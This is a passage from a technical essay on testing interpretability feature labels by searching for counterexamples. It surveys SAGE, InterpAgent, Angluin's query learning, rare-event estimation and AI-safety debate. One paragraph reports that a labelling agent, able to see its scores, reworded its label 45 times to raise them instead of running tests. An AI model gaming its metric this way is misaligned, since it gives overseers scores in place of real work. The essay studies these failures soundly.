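Without a control, though, nobody knows what rate to expect for a label that most people would accept. For a hypothetical feature labelled "football", Gemini would write passages that use "goal", "match" and "pitch" but aren't about football, and the feature might well fire on some of them. Gemini would also write accounts of a game that avoid all the usual words, and the feature might well miss many of those. A researcher might still regard "football" as a good label.

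Gemini also had too many roles. It proposed the pattern, wrote the passages, decided which of them contained reasoning and gave the verdict, though it couldn't influence the activations, which came from the model under test. Ma and colleagues reviewed the passages by hand, which offers some protection, but several are still doubtful. One of the "non-reasoning" passages for feature 14872 describes working out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for the pre-drilled holes. In one for feature 4510, somebody has to reach a ventilation shaft before the guards return. Both look like deliberative planning, which Ma and colleagues count as reasoning.

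Some paraphrases have the opposite problem, keeping the conclusion but dropping the steps that led to it. One for feature 491 merely states that ethical risks in AI are greatest during data collection. A reasoning feature should not activate on a paraphrase like this. The sums about marbles and cookies are better tests because they keep the steps.

No one searched for counterexamples to the new descriptions. All three chore passages for feature 4010 contain the word "truly" and a sentence beginning with "We", as well as the phrase "First, I need to". Gemini may have added these words because they also activate the feature, and no passage tests them separately from the phrase. Another feature in the same layer, 13167, got almost the same description. That description can be complete for both features only if they fire on the same inputs. The search gives good evidence that "reasoning" is the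 wrong label for feature 4010, but much weaker evidence that "First, I need to" is the right one.

The way Ma and colleagues chose candidate features also matters. They kept 64 tokens of each chain of thought. If these were the first 64, as is usual when researchers truncate text, the contrast would favour features that respond to how a solution begins and might miss a feature that tracks a deduction halfway through a long proof. About half of the 20 final descriptions they print for one configuration involve first-person planning phrases such as "I need to".

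Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to the models, SAEs and methods they studied. They acknowledge that their definition may exclude features that contribute to reasoning indirectly, and that reasoning may depend on many features acting together across layers, so the absence of a reasoning feature doesn't imply that the model can't reason. They also note that the search depends on Gemini's abilities and isn't exhaustive. An incomplete search would be a serious weakness if some features had survived, but it can't explain why all of them failed.

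Ma and colleagues also amplified three features and saw minimal changes on benchmarks, whereas Galichin and colleagues report gains. They treat this experiment as supplementary, and neither group's result shows whether the input label is right. Ma and colleagues point out that other researchers have raised benchmark scores just by inserting "wait" where a model was about to stop thinking. Amplifying a feature that detects "First, I need to" could likewise prolong a chain of thought. "Reasoning" might then fairly describe the feature's effect on the output even though it poorly describes when the feature fires.

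### When does a failing input refute a label?

On the strict reading, a single exception makes a label false. *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of this form for whole SAEs, under which the match between features and meaning breaks down if even one pair of inputs has similar meanings but very different features, or the reverse.

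On the statistical reading, a label is a claim about how often it fails on a stated distribution of text. "Fires on reasoning" might mean that the label and the feature disagree on fewer than 1% of web passages. One failing input can't refute that claim, and neither can a hundred, if someone went looking for them. What counts is how common such inputs are. If every passage belongs to one kind c, then

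failure rate = Σ_c P(c) × r(c)

where P(c) is the share of the text that belongs to kind c, and r(c) is the share of that kind on which the label fails. A deliberate search is good at finding kinds of text with a high r(c). It gives no information about P(c), which has to come from a sample.

The two methods therefore work well together. After finding the passage about the front door, a researcher could search a corpus for "First, I need to", draw a random sample of the matches, and check how many contain reasoning and how many activate the feature. Suppose the phrase occurs in 2,000 passages of web text, the feature fires on exactly those passages, and 500 of them contain reasoning. The recall of the label "reasoning" is then 0.25. In a corpus of worked mathematics problems, all 2,000 passages might contain reasoning, and recall would be 1.00. The counterexample is valid in both cases, but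 it matters far more to someone who reads web text.

The statistical reading suits someone browsing a dictionary, and the strict reading suits a monitor meant to catch every harmful request.

A rare failing input can also be strong evidence if it distinguishes between two labels. On the chains of thought that activate feature 4010 most, the labels "reasoning" and "First, I need to" make nearly the same predictions, so more text like that won't help us choose between them. Their predictions differ on the passage about wiping the table, where the feature fires, as the phrase label predicts. A few well-chosen passages can therefore be more useful than thousands of random ones, because they can show that a label names the wrong thing.

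### Vague labels, unnatural text and small edits

A label's defender can argue that the label was vague and that the supposed counterexample depends on an uncharitable reading of it. "Reasoning" is vague, and if planning how to assemble a bookshelf counts as reasoning, the feature's firing on that passage fits the label.

This defence works less well when a label fails in both directions. Widening "reasoning" to include everyday planning explains why the feature fired on some of the ordinary passages, but the label still covers the sums on which it didn't fire. Narrowing it to "reasoning announced in the first person" explains the sums but not the front door passage, which has the announcement without the reasoning. To explain both, the defender has to replace the original label with something close to "the phrase 'First, I need to'". And if a label is so vague that its defender can always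 deny that a passage is a counterexample, it hardly predicts anything.

Another defence is that the text was unnatural. Some of Gemini's passages are odd, including one about the existential dread of a melted snowman. The passages meant to activate features 444, 1430 and 14138 have double asterisks around the trigger words. If the asterisks went into the model too, they may have contributed to the result.

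Odd text is a fair test only if the label is supposed to apply to it. A label used for browsing web text needn't cover trigger words strung together into sentences, but one used in a monitor may have to cover text that people write strangely on purpose. An SAE may also represent unusual text badly, because it learns from ordinary text. A researcher can check this by measuring the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² on the counterexample. If the error is far higher than usual, the feature's activation there is less meaningful. Many of these passages can't be dismissed as odd, though, since anyone might write "First, I need to unlock the front door" in a story or a message.

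The most general objection is that some small edit might break any label, even a good one. Li and colleagues found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the input could alter SAE-based interpretations in most of the settings they tried, without much effect on the language model's output. If that holds for features in general, a powerful enough search will find a counterexample to nearly every label. On the strict reading, those labels would all be false, and finding a counterexample would no longer help to tell a good label from a bad one.

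A counterexample is useful, rather than a glitch, if it generalises. The door, the table and the coat have little in common apart from their wording, yet all three made feature 4010 fire. Someone can describe that pattern, predict the result for a new chore, and write a better label. If the feature fired on the door but not on the table, and no description captured the difference, the problem would be in the feature, and rewording the label would not fix it. Such instability is still a problem for anyone who wants to use the feature as a monitor, and a fair test of the label should report it separately.

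### What to settle before the search

Most of these disputes arise because people decide what counts as a failure after seeing one. In a fair test, they decide in advance, starting with the domain, which is the kind of text the label is supposed to apply to. The front door example counts against the label for feature 4010 if the domain is English prose, but not if it is chains of thought. Either domain is defensible if chosen beforehand. If the choice is made afterwards, a defender can exclude every failure, and an attacker can keep widening the domain until the label fails.

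The activation thresholds for firing and silence also need to be specified. Ma and colleagues stated theirs precisely, but tied both to M, the highest activation on the reasoning text. A single outlier passage that doubled M would double the activation needed to count as firing, and would make it easier for a paraphrase to count as silent. A threshold based on a measure such as the 95th percentile of firing activations would be steadier.

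The judge, who decides whether the label covers a passage, should be someone other than the passage's writer and should decide before anyone measures the activation. For a label like "reasoning", several judges are better than one, and passages on which they disagree shouldn't count for or against the label. This rule would probably exclude the bookshelf passage and keep the ones about the front door and the marbles.

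Finally, whoever runs the test has to state the search budget, including the number of attempts, what the searcher knows about the feature, and how many counterexamples it takes to reject the label. Without this information, surviving a search means little. If 50 independent attempts all fail to break a label, the searcher's true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. After five failed attempts, it could be as high as 45%. These limits apply only to that searcher, and a better one might succeed on the first try. The budget should also cover a control label, attacked with the same number of attempts and judged in the same way. If the control breaks just as often, the counterexamples aren't evidence against the tested label in particular.

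## Can counterexample search be automated?

OpenAI automated a version of counterexample search in 2023, as part of its GPT-2 project. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to a label, the researchers measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 revised the label based on the results. For the label "the word 'stop'", GPT-4 might propose "the bus stop" and, if the neuron didn't activate on it, change the label to "the word 'stop' after 'don't'". OpenAI reported that this step raised scores, but its announcement doesn't give the size of the gain. The project graded labels by simulation, which rarely penalises a label for being too broad, so even a large improvement in precision might have barely changed the score.

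### What a written test can reveal

As with generation scoring, a program that writes only texts meant to fit the label can show that the label is too broad, but not that it is too narrow.

People make the same mistake of testing only examples that fit their guess. Peter Wason (1960), in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. After each triple, he told them whether it fitted. Someone who suspected "numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" both times, and confidently announce that rule. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only 6 of the 29 participants found it without first announcing a wrong one. The triple 1, 2, 3 would have refuted "up by two", but someone testing only triples that go up by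 two wouldn't try it.

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987), Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha called this habit a positive test strategy and argued that it is often sensible. It fails in Wason's task because the suspected rule lies entirely inside the real one. When the suspected rule is wider than the real one, only positive tests can refute it. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow, like the suspected rule in Wason's task, while "the word stop" is too wide.

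Positive tests, which use texts that the label covers, are far more efficient when the feature is rare. Suppose a feature fires on a share f of all text, and its label covers an equal share but wrongly includes a share e of all text and wrongly omits the same amount. A random text that the label covers is then a counterexample with probability e/f, compared with e/(1 − f) for a random text outside the label. The covered text is (1 − f)/f times as likely to be a counterexample, or 999 times for a feature that fires in 0.1% of passages. Writing texts to fit the label is therefore a good way to start, while texts outside the label are nearly useless unless the searcher has a reason to choose them.

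A rival label can suggest which sentences to test. Suppose a feature is labeled "stop after don't", but someone suspects that it also fires on "stop" after "won't". They can test a sentence containing "won't stop", and if the feature fires, the original label is too narrow. This method requires someone to think of the rival label. Reading corpus passages on which the feature fires takes less imagination, but it finds only what the corpus contains.

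Writing text that narrowly misses a label can also be hard. In 2024, EleutherAI considered asking models for counterexamples but said they weren't good at consistently writing negations, or sequences that almost contain a concept. The observation was informal, and newer models seem better at this. Gemini 3 Pro needed only one or two rounds to break most of the "reasoning" labels in the search by Ma, Liang and colleagues. That result doesn't show how often a text meant as a near miss is one, and several of Gemini's passages were doubtful.

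### How SAGE revises a label

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a search around rival labels and used GPT-5 for every role. GPT-5 first reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes four candidate labels. Its instructions are to make specific claims, such as "English -tion suffixes" instead of "English words", and to include at least one candidate about what should not activate the feature.

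For each candidate, GPT-5 then writes a text that should activate the feature strongly if the candidate is right. SAGE runs the text through the language model and the SAE and returns the activation to GPT-5. GPT-5 accepts the candidate if the feature fires as predicted, and rejects it if repeated tests fail. If the result partly matches the prediction, GPT-5 rewrites the candidate and tests it again. If the result contradicts the prediction, GPT-5 keeps the candidate for now and tries a different text to find out why.

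Once GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every candidate, or has run out of turns, it reviews the evidence. It can request two or three more tests per candidate, including controls that should not activate the feature, and can repeat the review up to three times. It then combines the accepted candidates into a final label, which may have several parts.

One feature in Qwen3-4B had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". In SAGE's tests, the feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't", and the new label covers only "can't". The old label was clearly too broad. Another of Han and colleagues' examples is less convincing. A feature in Gemma 2 2B had a label about multithreading synchronization (how programs coordinate parallel tasks), "especially lock-related constructs". The feature did not activate when SAGE tested "He turned the lock on the door", and the new label excludes ordinary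 locks. But the old label didn't cover door locks either, so the test didn't contradict it.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with one-shot labels, both written by GPT-5, on ten random features from each of four layers in three models. They measured generative accuracy and predictive accuracy, each averaged over the four layers. Generative accuracy is a generation score that counts a sentence only if it raises the feature's activation above half its maximum in the original ten passages. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on held-out passages with high, medium and low activations.

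| Model | Generative accuracy, one-shot | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, one-shot | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy nearly doubled overall, from 0.30 to 0.59. But it measures almost the same thing as SAGE's own test for accepting a label, which is whether texts written to fit the label activate the feature. Neither can detect a label that is too narrow. Predictive accuracy is better at detecting this because it uses passages that weren't written to fit the label, and it rose by only 0.07 on average. It didn't rise at all in one layer of Qwen3-4B, although results for single layers are weak evidence because each layer had only ten features. The most likely explanation for the smaller gain is that SAGE mostly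 corrects labels that are too broad.

More rival labels didn't help much. In a separate comparison, predictive accuracy was 0.648 with five initial candidates, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen. Han and colleagues call ten the default here, although their main set-up specifies four. They found that the extra candidates were often redundant. Because a single model soon starts repeating itself, asking it for more candidates is a poor substitute for using a searcher with a different approach.

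### Do other agents improve labels?

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, test each candidate label with a system called InterpAgent, which writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. It ranks the candidates on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and Cohen's d, then proposes revisions based on the weakest ones. One feature's initial label was about "knowledge and understanding expressions" in technology and troubleshooting. The revised labels all described the text as informal French.

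Marin-Llobet and Ferrando checked whether the original label or a revised one ranked first after up to four rounds of revision. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, though the last figure comes from only 60 features. These rates are less impressive than they look, because if four revised labels compete with one original and all five are equally good, a revised label will rank first 80% of the time by chance. The chance level is lower when the loop stops early or the revisions are near-copies of one another, as they were for the French feature. Even so, a fairer comparison would choose one revised label in advance and test it against the original on new text. The rankings also used the same measures that had guided the revisions.

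Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent the widest range of tests but found no improvement over one-shot labels. The agent could write texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, pairs that differ in one element, and texts designed to break the current label. For example, when a feature fired on recorded evidence, the agent wrote sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" was enough to activate it. On 27 features of Gemma 2 2B, the agent's labels averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and an embedding score, compared with 83.8% for one-shot labels from Delphi.

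The agent could see its scores while it worked, and it often tried to raise them instead of running tests. In one run it tested four theories over five rounds, then reworded its label 45 times for a gain of 2%. An agent with a budget for finding counterexamples will apparently use it to reword its label if rewording raises the score. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the label with the highest score did better than both the agent and Delphi.

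The agent's labels may also have been better in ways the scores didn't reflect. Human experts who tested features by hand averaged only 67.6%. One of them wrote that a feature fires on "so far", "thus far" and "to date". This label got 59% on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", got 97.5%. If the sample contained few cases of "thus far", Delphi's label lost little by leaving them out. But that doesn't explain why the longer label did so badly. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that its qualifications led the scorer to make mistakes. They consider the human labels better by their own criteria, but an outside judge would have made that more convincing.

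The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. Running it on a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $6,400 to $27,900, compared with about $3 for one-shot labels at the price Paulo and colleagues reported. Agents are therefore affordable for a few hundred features that someone plans to rely on, but rarely for a whole dictionary.

Scores can also rise without any designed tests. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron's label into separate concepts, then has a language model revise the description of each one, using its earlier descriptions and their scores on held-out text. The model doesn't write texts to test particular claims. Scores rose by about 0.05 to 0.10 and levelled off after about five rounds. SAGE's average gain in predictive accuracy is in the same range, though the two systems label different things and use different tests, so the gains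 aren't directly comparable. Still, a gain of that size doesn't show that SAGE's search for counterexamples caused it. Testing that would require a control that uses the same number of tokens on revision without running new tests.

MAIA, an older agent from 2024 that studies neurons in image models, had a better method of evaluation. According to David Atkinson and Sheridan Feucht's lecture notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), it uses GPT-4V to generate images, edit them, observe the neuron's activations and plan the next experiment. To compare MAIA's labels with those from an older method and from people, the researchers gave each label to a fresh copy of GPT-4, which wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones. For each label, a different copy then picked from all 42 prompts the seven most likely and the seven least likely to activate the neuron.

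This tests a label partly on prompts written for other labels. If MAIA's label is too narrow and a rival label covers more, the seven least likely prompts may include some that activate the neuron. But the prompts still come only from the three labels, so an exception that all three miss would probably stay hidden.

### Tests with a known answer

When a search misses an exception to a real feature's label, no one knows unless someone finds it later. Sarah Schwettmann, Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *FIND* by building functions themselves, so they knew the right description of each one. Some functions work on numbers and others on text, and some behave differently in a small part of their input range. Language-model agents could choose inputs and see the outputs before describing each function.

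The agents could often describe a function's general behaviour but tended to miss local details. For example, if a function doubles every number except those between 40 and 45, an agent that tries 1, 10 and 100 will see doubling each time and have no reason to try 42. An absorbed word, such as "snake" for a "starts with S" feature, is the same kind of exception. Agents did better when Schwettmann and colleagues gave them relevant inputs to start from. This is encouraging for feature labels because a corpus can supply such inputs, but they will help only if the exception appears in the passages the agent receives.

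Other tests with known answers have been easier. Atkinson and Feucht describe one for SASC, a method that summarises the phrases that a text function responds to most strongly. SASC recovered the right description for 88% of artificial functions, and for about 67% when the researchers added noise or restricted the corpus. But each function measured how close a text was to a single key phrase, so there were no built-in exceptions for SASC to miss. MAIA's creators also built artificial neurons, and human judges clearly preferred its labels to the older method's and slightly preferred them to labels written by people. These preferences don't show whether MAIA's labels included every exception.

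The main results for SAGE and InterpAgent come from features whose true behaviour is unknown, so they don't show whether newer agents are better at finding local details. The newer agents may well be better, since they use much stronger models than those of 2023. Testing them on functions with planted exceptions would take few resources, and would also show how often they miss exceptions at each search budget.

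### Searching without a writer

A program can also search for inputs directly, without a language model to imagine them. For an SAE feature, it can work with w·x + b, the feature's activation before ReLU, which still varies when the feature is silent. Let eᵢ be the list of numbers that represents the token at position i, and gᵢ the gradient of w·x + b with respect to eᵢ. Replacing that token with a token v changes the value by roughly

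gᵢ·(e_v − eᵢ)

One gradient calculation can estimate the effect of every possible single-token replacement. A search program then runs the most promising replacements through the model, keeps the best and repeats. Ben Thompson, Zygimantas Straznickas and Michael Sklar (2024) developed a search of this kind in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*. It looks for text that strongly activates a chosen neuron or direction and is also fluent, because searching for high activation alone tends to produce gibberish.

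Gradient-based search is well suited to exposing labels that are too narrow, because it can find text that activates the feature without anyone having guessed a rival label. It is harder to use on labels that are too broad. The program would have to lower the activation while keeping the text within the label, but a label written in words has no gradient, so a person or another model has to judge whether each result still fits. Even fluent results may be unlike anything people write, which makes it unclear whether the label was supposed to apply to them.

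Finding such a text doesn't show how common it is. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) studied how often a small language model would predict a particular token on inputs from a stated distribution, when the event was too rare for ordinary sampling.

One of Wu and Hilton's approaches was importance sampling, which Oikarinen and colleagues used for ratings of image neurons. Wu and Hilton's version used gradients to favour inputs that produce the rare output, then weighted those inputs to match the original distribution. Their other approach extrapolated from the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, without needing to find the rare output. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both were better than plain sampling.

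For a feature label, the rare event would be the feature firing on text that the label doesn't cover. Importance sampling could find these counterexamples and also estimate how often they occur, which a deliberate search can't do by itself. The method would need text whose probability a program can calculate, such as a language model's own output, and a judge that seldom makes mistakes. It can also miss a whole type of failure. Suppose two unrelated contexts each produce a counterexample once in 100,000 passages, and the search almost never reaches the second. The estimate will usually be half the true rate, and the error won't be visible in the sample.

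### Does anyone else attack the revised label?

When a model revises a label until it passes the model's own tests, the label may still fail on tests the model wouldn't generate. A second searcher that didn't help write the label could look for these failures. SAGE has no second searcher, since GPT-5 proposes the labels, designs the tests and decides when the evidence is sufficient. InterpAgent's win rates likewise depend on the measures that guided its revisions. MAIA's evaluation comes closer to an independent check because fresh copies of GPT-4 write and select the prompts, but these copies illustrate the labels rather than look for counterexamples.

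*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, which applies counterexample search to explanations of a model's behaviour and separates the searcher from the judge. In one case, the language model Gemma made a coding error, and the explanation was that misleading parameter names had caused it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. An investigator agent runs 5 to 15 experiments of this kind for each behaviour, editing the prompt and measuring how much the behaviour's frequency changes. Each frequency is estimated from 30 responses, so its standard error can be as high as 9 percentage points, and small effects are easy to miss.

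An independent judge then scores how well the experiments support the explanation. It can reject a badly supported explanation, but it designs no experiments of its own, so it is less likely to discover a cause that the investigator never tested. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or to leave out important details, so they rely only on the measured effects of the edits as ground truth. They also found that reading the model's internal activity, with an SAE or either of two other tools, didn't help an agent predict which edits would change the behaviour. For claims like these, running the experiment is still much better evidence than reading the features.

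To test revised feature labels directly, researchers could give a different model the one-shot label and the final label for the same feature, without revealing which is which. The model would search for counterexamples to each label with the same budget, and a separate judge would assess them. The researchers would have to count text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature separately from text that activates the feature but doesn't fit the label. A loop like SAGE's could reduce the first kind of failure simply by narrowing the labels, and the new model would then find more of the second.

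## Is finding a counterexample harder than writing the label?

A language model can write a plausible label in one step, at a cost of a small fraction of a cent. Checking the label could mean confirming that a proposed counterexample is real, finding one, or establishing that none exists. These tasks differ enormously in difficulty, so whether checking is harder than writing depends on which one is meant.

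### Confirming, finding and ruling out

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) gives a definition that works for claims of any kind. A claim consists of conditions H and a proposition P, and it is true if

H(x) ⟹ P(x) for every input x

A counterexample is an input x* for which H(x*) is true and P(x*) is false. To test whether a label is too broad, we let H be "the label covers x" and P be "the feature fires on x". To test whether it is too narrow, we swap them.

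Confirming a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network and one judgement about whether the label covers the text. People may disagree about that judgement when the label is vague, such as "reasoning", but they still have only one short text to consider.

The effort needed to find a counterexample varies, since a searcher may succeed on the first try or never. However, one counterexample is enough to reject a label that is meant to hold without exception, whether it came from a lucky guess or a clever experiment.

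Establishing that no counterexample exists would mean checking every possible text. All anyone can offer instead is a search that failed, and its value depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose 80% of the labels in a dictionary have a serious fault, and a search exposes 90% of the faulty ones. A label that survives still has a 29% chance of being faulty:

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.29

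If the search exposes only 10% of the faulty labels, the chance is 78%, so surviving it is almost no evidence that a label is correct. The report from either search would be that nobody found a counterexample, so telling the two apart requires trying the search on labels with known faults.

### Thinking of the rival first

Searching for a counterexample is arguably creative work, because choosing what to test can require thinking of another label. Suppose a feature labelled "stop after don't" also fires on "stop" after "won't". Testing "please don't stop" and "the bus stop" would not expose the error, because the label predicts both correctly. Someone who deliberately tests "won't stop" already has a second label in mind, "stop after don't or won't".

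If A is the label and B is the rival, the useful tests are the texts in

S(A) △ S(B)

which is the set of texts that exactly one of the two labels covers. A test on any of these texts refutes either A or B. If B keeps surviving, it becomes the new label, and the searcher has done the labeller's job in the course of designing a test.

Random draws and gradient-based searches don't need a rival, and in a deliberate test the rival doesn't have to be right. Suppose the searcher wrongly suspects that the feature fires on every "stop". In the invented set of 100 sentences, 70 have no "don't", and 20 of those contain "won't". If the searcher draws five of the 70 at random, at least one will contain "won't stop" about 82% of the time. So a false rival can still lead to a counterexample to a false label, as long as it directs the search to roughly the right kind of text.

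Finding a counterexample is much harder than writing the label when the label fails on inputs nobody would think to test. Gurnee and colleagues' hockey neuron appeared to respond to Canada. Someone testing the label "names of hockey players" might try football players or hockey equipment, but would have little reason to try a sentence about the weather in Ottawa.

Someone who has the correct label can usually find a counterexample to a wrong one by comparing the two and writing a text on which they differ. Finding a counterexample is therefore seldom much harder than writing the correct label. But it can be far harder than writing a plausible label, which is all a one-shot pipeline does.

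### Learning from queries and counterexamples

Conversely, a supply of counterexamples can make it easy to write the correct label. The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved this for one family of rules in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987). The learner must identify an unknown set of strings by asking a teacher two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the set. An equivalence query proposes a description of the whole set, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a string that the description gets wrong.

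For a feature, the unknown set F contains the texts on which it fires. Anyone with access to the network and the SAE can answer a membership query by running both on the text. An equivalence query is harder to answer because it requires either producing a counterexample or showing that none exists.

Angluin's proof covers regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading each one once from left to right. Suppose a feature fires on any text in which "stop" comes directly after "don't" or "won't", and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. Angluin's algorithm, L*, starts by testing each word on its own, finds that none makes the feature fire, and proposes that it never fires. The teacher returns "don't stop". This shows that the words before "stop" matter, so L* tries every word in the vocabulary in front of "stop". This turns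 up "won't", which nobody had suspected. After about 300,000 tests, L* proposes the correct rule, and the teacher confirms it.

The example needed only one counterexample, which a corpus would have supplied anyway. In general, L* needs fewer counterexamples than the rule has states. For rules like this one, the labeller can run the network many times instead of having to imagine the rule, but the teacher's job of finding counterexamples remains difficult. Real features depend on longer and messier contexts, so there is no such guarantee for them.

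Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, breaks the equivalence query into parts that correspond to the two ways a label can fail.

| Query | What it asks about a label | What comes with the answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Subset | Does the feature fire on everything the label covers? | a text showing that the label is too broad |
| Superset | Does the label cover everything on which the feature fires? | a text showing that the label is too narrow |
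| Equivalence | Are both true? | a text of either kind |

She also describes a strategy that needs very few counterexamples. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate labels, one of which is correct, and proposes a label that predicts whatever the majority of the remaining candidates predict for each text. If the proposed label is wrong, the counterexample contradicts at least half of the candidates, and the learner discards them. Twenty counterexamples are enough to reduce a million candidates to one. Somebody still has to do the creative work of writing the list and supplying the counterexamples, but the strategy suggests that each counterexample is worth a good deal of effort to find.

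Since no perfect teacher exists, Angluin considers replacing it with random sampling. Before accepting its i-th proposal, the learner draws

qᵢ = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random texts and checks the proposal on each. A proposal that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of texts survives all these checks with probability at most (1 − ε)^qᵢ, which is no more than δ/2ⁱ. Adding this up over all the proposals gives less than δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the label that the learner accepts is wrong on at most a fraction ε of texts.

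With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the first proposal needs only about 3,700 texts. But for a feature that fires in 0.1% of texts, even the label "never fires" meets that standard, so ε has to be much smaller than the firing rate.

### One trigger among 125 trillion sequences

Angluin's 1988 paper describes a worst case in which the unknown set contains only one of the 2ⁿ binary strings of length n. The learner may ask membership and subset queries, as well as equivalence queries about any single string. Each "no" eliminates only one possibility, so the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries. A single superset query would reveal the string.

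The same thing could happen with a feature. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", exactly as its label predicts, but also on one particular sequence of three unrelated tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that sequence is one of

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

possibilities. At a million sequences per second, trying them all would take about four years, and a four-token trigger would take 50,000 times as long. A corpus of 10 billion tokens contains less than 0.01% of the possible three-token sequences. L* would miss the trigger too unless the teacher returned it, because its own tests only recombine words around the examples it already has.

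With random sampling, the learner may accept a label that omits the trigger if the trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, because the label is then wrong on hardly any of that text. Angluin shows that the number of samples needed to approximately learn a single hidden string grows only in proportion to n, whereas exact learning needs up to 2ⁿ − 1 queries. Needing fewer samples doesn't help much if an attacker might find the trigger and use it.

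The figure of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ assumes that a test shows only whether the feature fired. Someone with the weights can also read w·x + b, the value that gradient-based searches use. If each correct token raises this value on its own, the searcher can find the three tokens one position at a time, in at most 150,000 tests. Using the gradient can reduce the number of tests further. But if the value stays flat until all three tokens are in place, neither the value nor its gradient helps. How often this happens in trained networks is an empirical question.

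An older experiment shows how much the inside of a network can help in finding counterexamples. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) ran L* on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running internal state. They answered membership queries by running the network. For equivalence queries, they grouped similar internal states to make a second, rough description of the network, looked for a sequence on which it and L*'s proposal gave different results, and ran the network on that sequence. If L*'s proposal was wrong, the sequence was a counterexample; if the rough description was wrong, they split one of its groups and started again. This procedure automates the rival-label argument, building the rival from the network's own states so that nobody has to think of one.

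One of their networks recognised balanced brackets with perfect accuracy on about 44,600 training sequences. The method found ten counterexamples to successive proposals, each in 11 seconds or less, while random sampling found two in 400 seconds. The description produced by the method agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training sequences, compared with 87.12% for the one produced by random sampling. Another network recognised simple email addresses and was perfect on its 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that this network also accepted "25.net", which is not an email address. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

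These networks were tiny and used alphabets of 28 and 38 symbols. Weiss and colleagues also point out that when the two descriptions agree, both may still be wrong about the network. They never got a good description of the email network. The last full description L* produced had 134 states and was barely better than chance on the training data. The method was good at showing that a simple description was wrong, even when it couldn't find a correct one.

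### The case that checking is easier

The worst case is a poor guide to how hard it is to find a counterexample in everyday checking, because features are unusually easy to test compared with weather or disease. A searcher gets each result almost at once and can run thousands of tests in parallel. One run also gives the activation of every feature in the dictionary, so a text written to break one label tests all the others without another run.

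Most wrong labels also fail on whole kinds of text, such as every ordinary use of "stop", rather than on a single hidden sequence, and a searcher has to find only one example. Ma, Liang and colleagues' search usually found a counterexample to the label "reasoning" within two rounds. A search can also be useful without being complete. In the invented dictionary above, the better search cut the share of faulty labels among the survivors from 80% to 29%.

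The searcher can also be another model. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in so much code, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily decide whether it is real. The person then only has to check the reported bug, which is the easiest of the three tasks.

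In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei turned this division of labour into a contest. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides which was more truthful and useful. They hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to refute one, because the liar has to keep the whole story consistent and the opponent needs to find only one flaw. In a small experiment, two programs that could see an entire image of a handwritten digit took turns revealing pixels to a weak classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

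A debate about a label, in which one model defends the label and another attacks it by proposing texts, would be simpler to judge. Running the network shows what the feature does on each text, so rhetoric can sway the judge only on whether the label covers that text. An attacker rewarded for winning also has a reason to search hard for counterexamples, while a model reviewing its own label may not.

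But both programs in the digit experiment could see the whole image, whereas in a debate about a label, neither side can see every text on which the feature fires. If neither can find the three-token trigger, the defender wins even though the label is wrong. Debate helps a judge use what the attacker can find, but it doesn't make the attacker's search exhaustive.

### Christiano and Wentworth on verification

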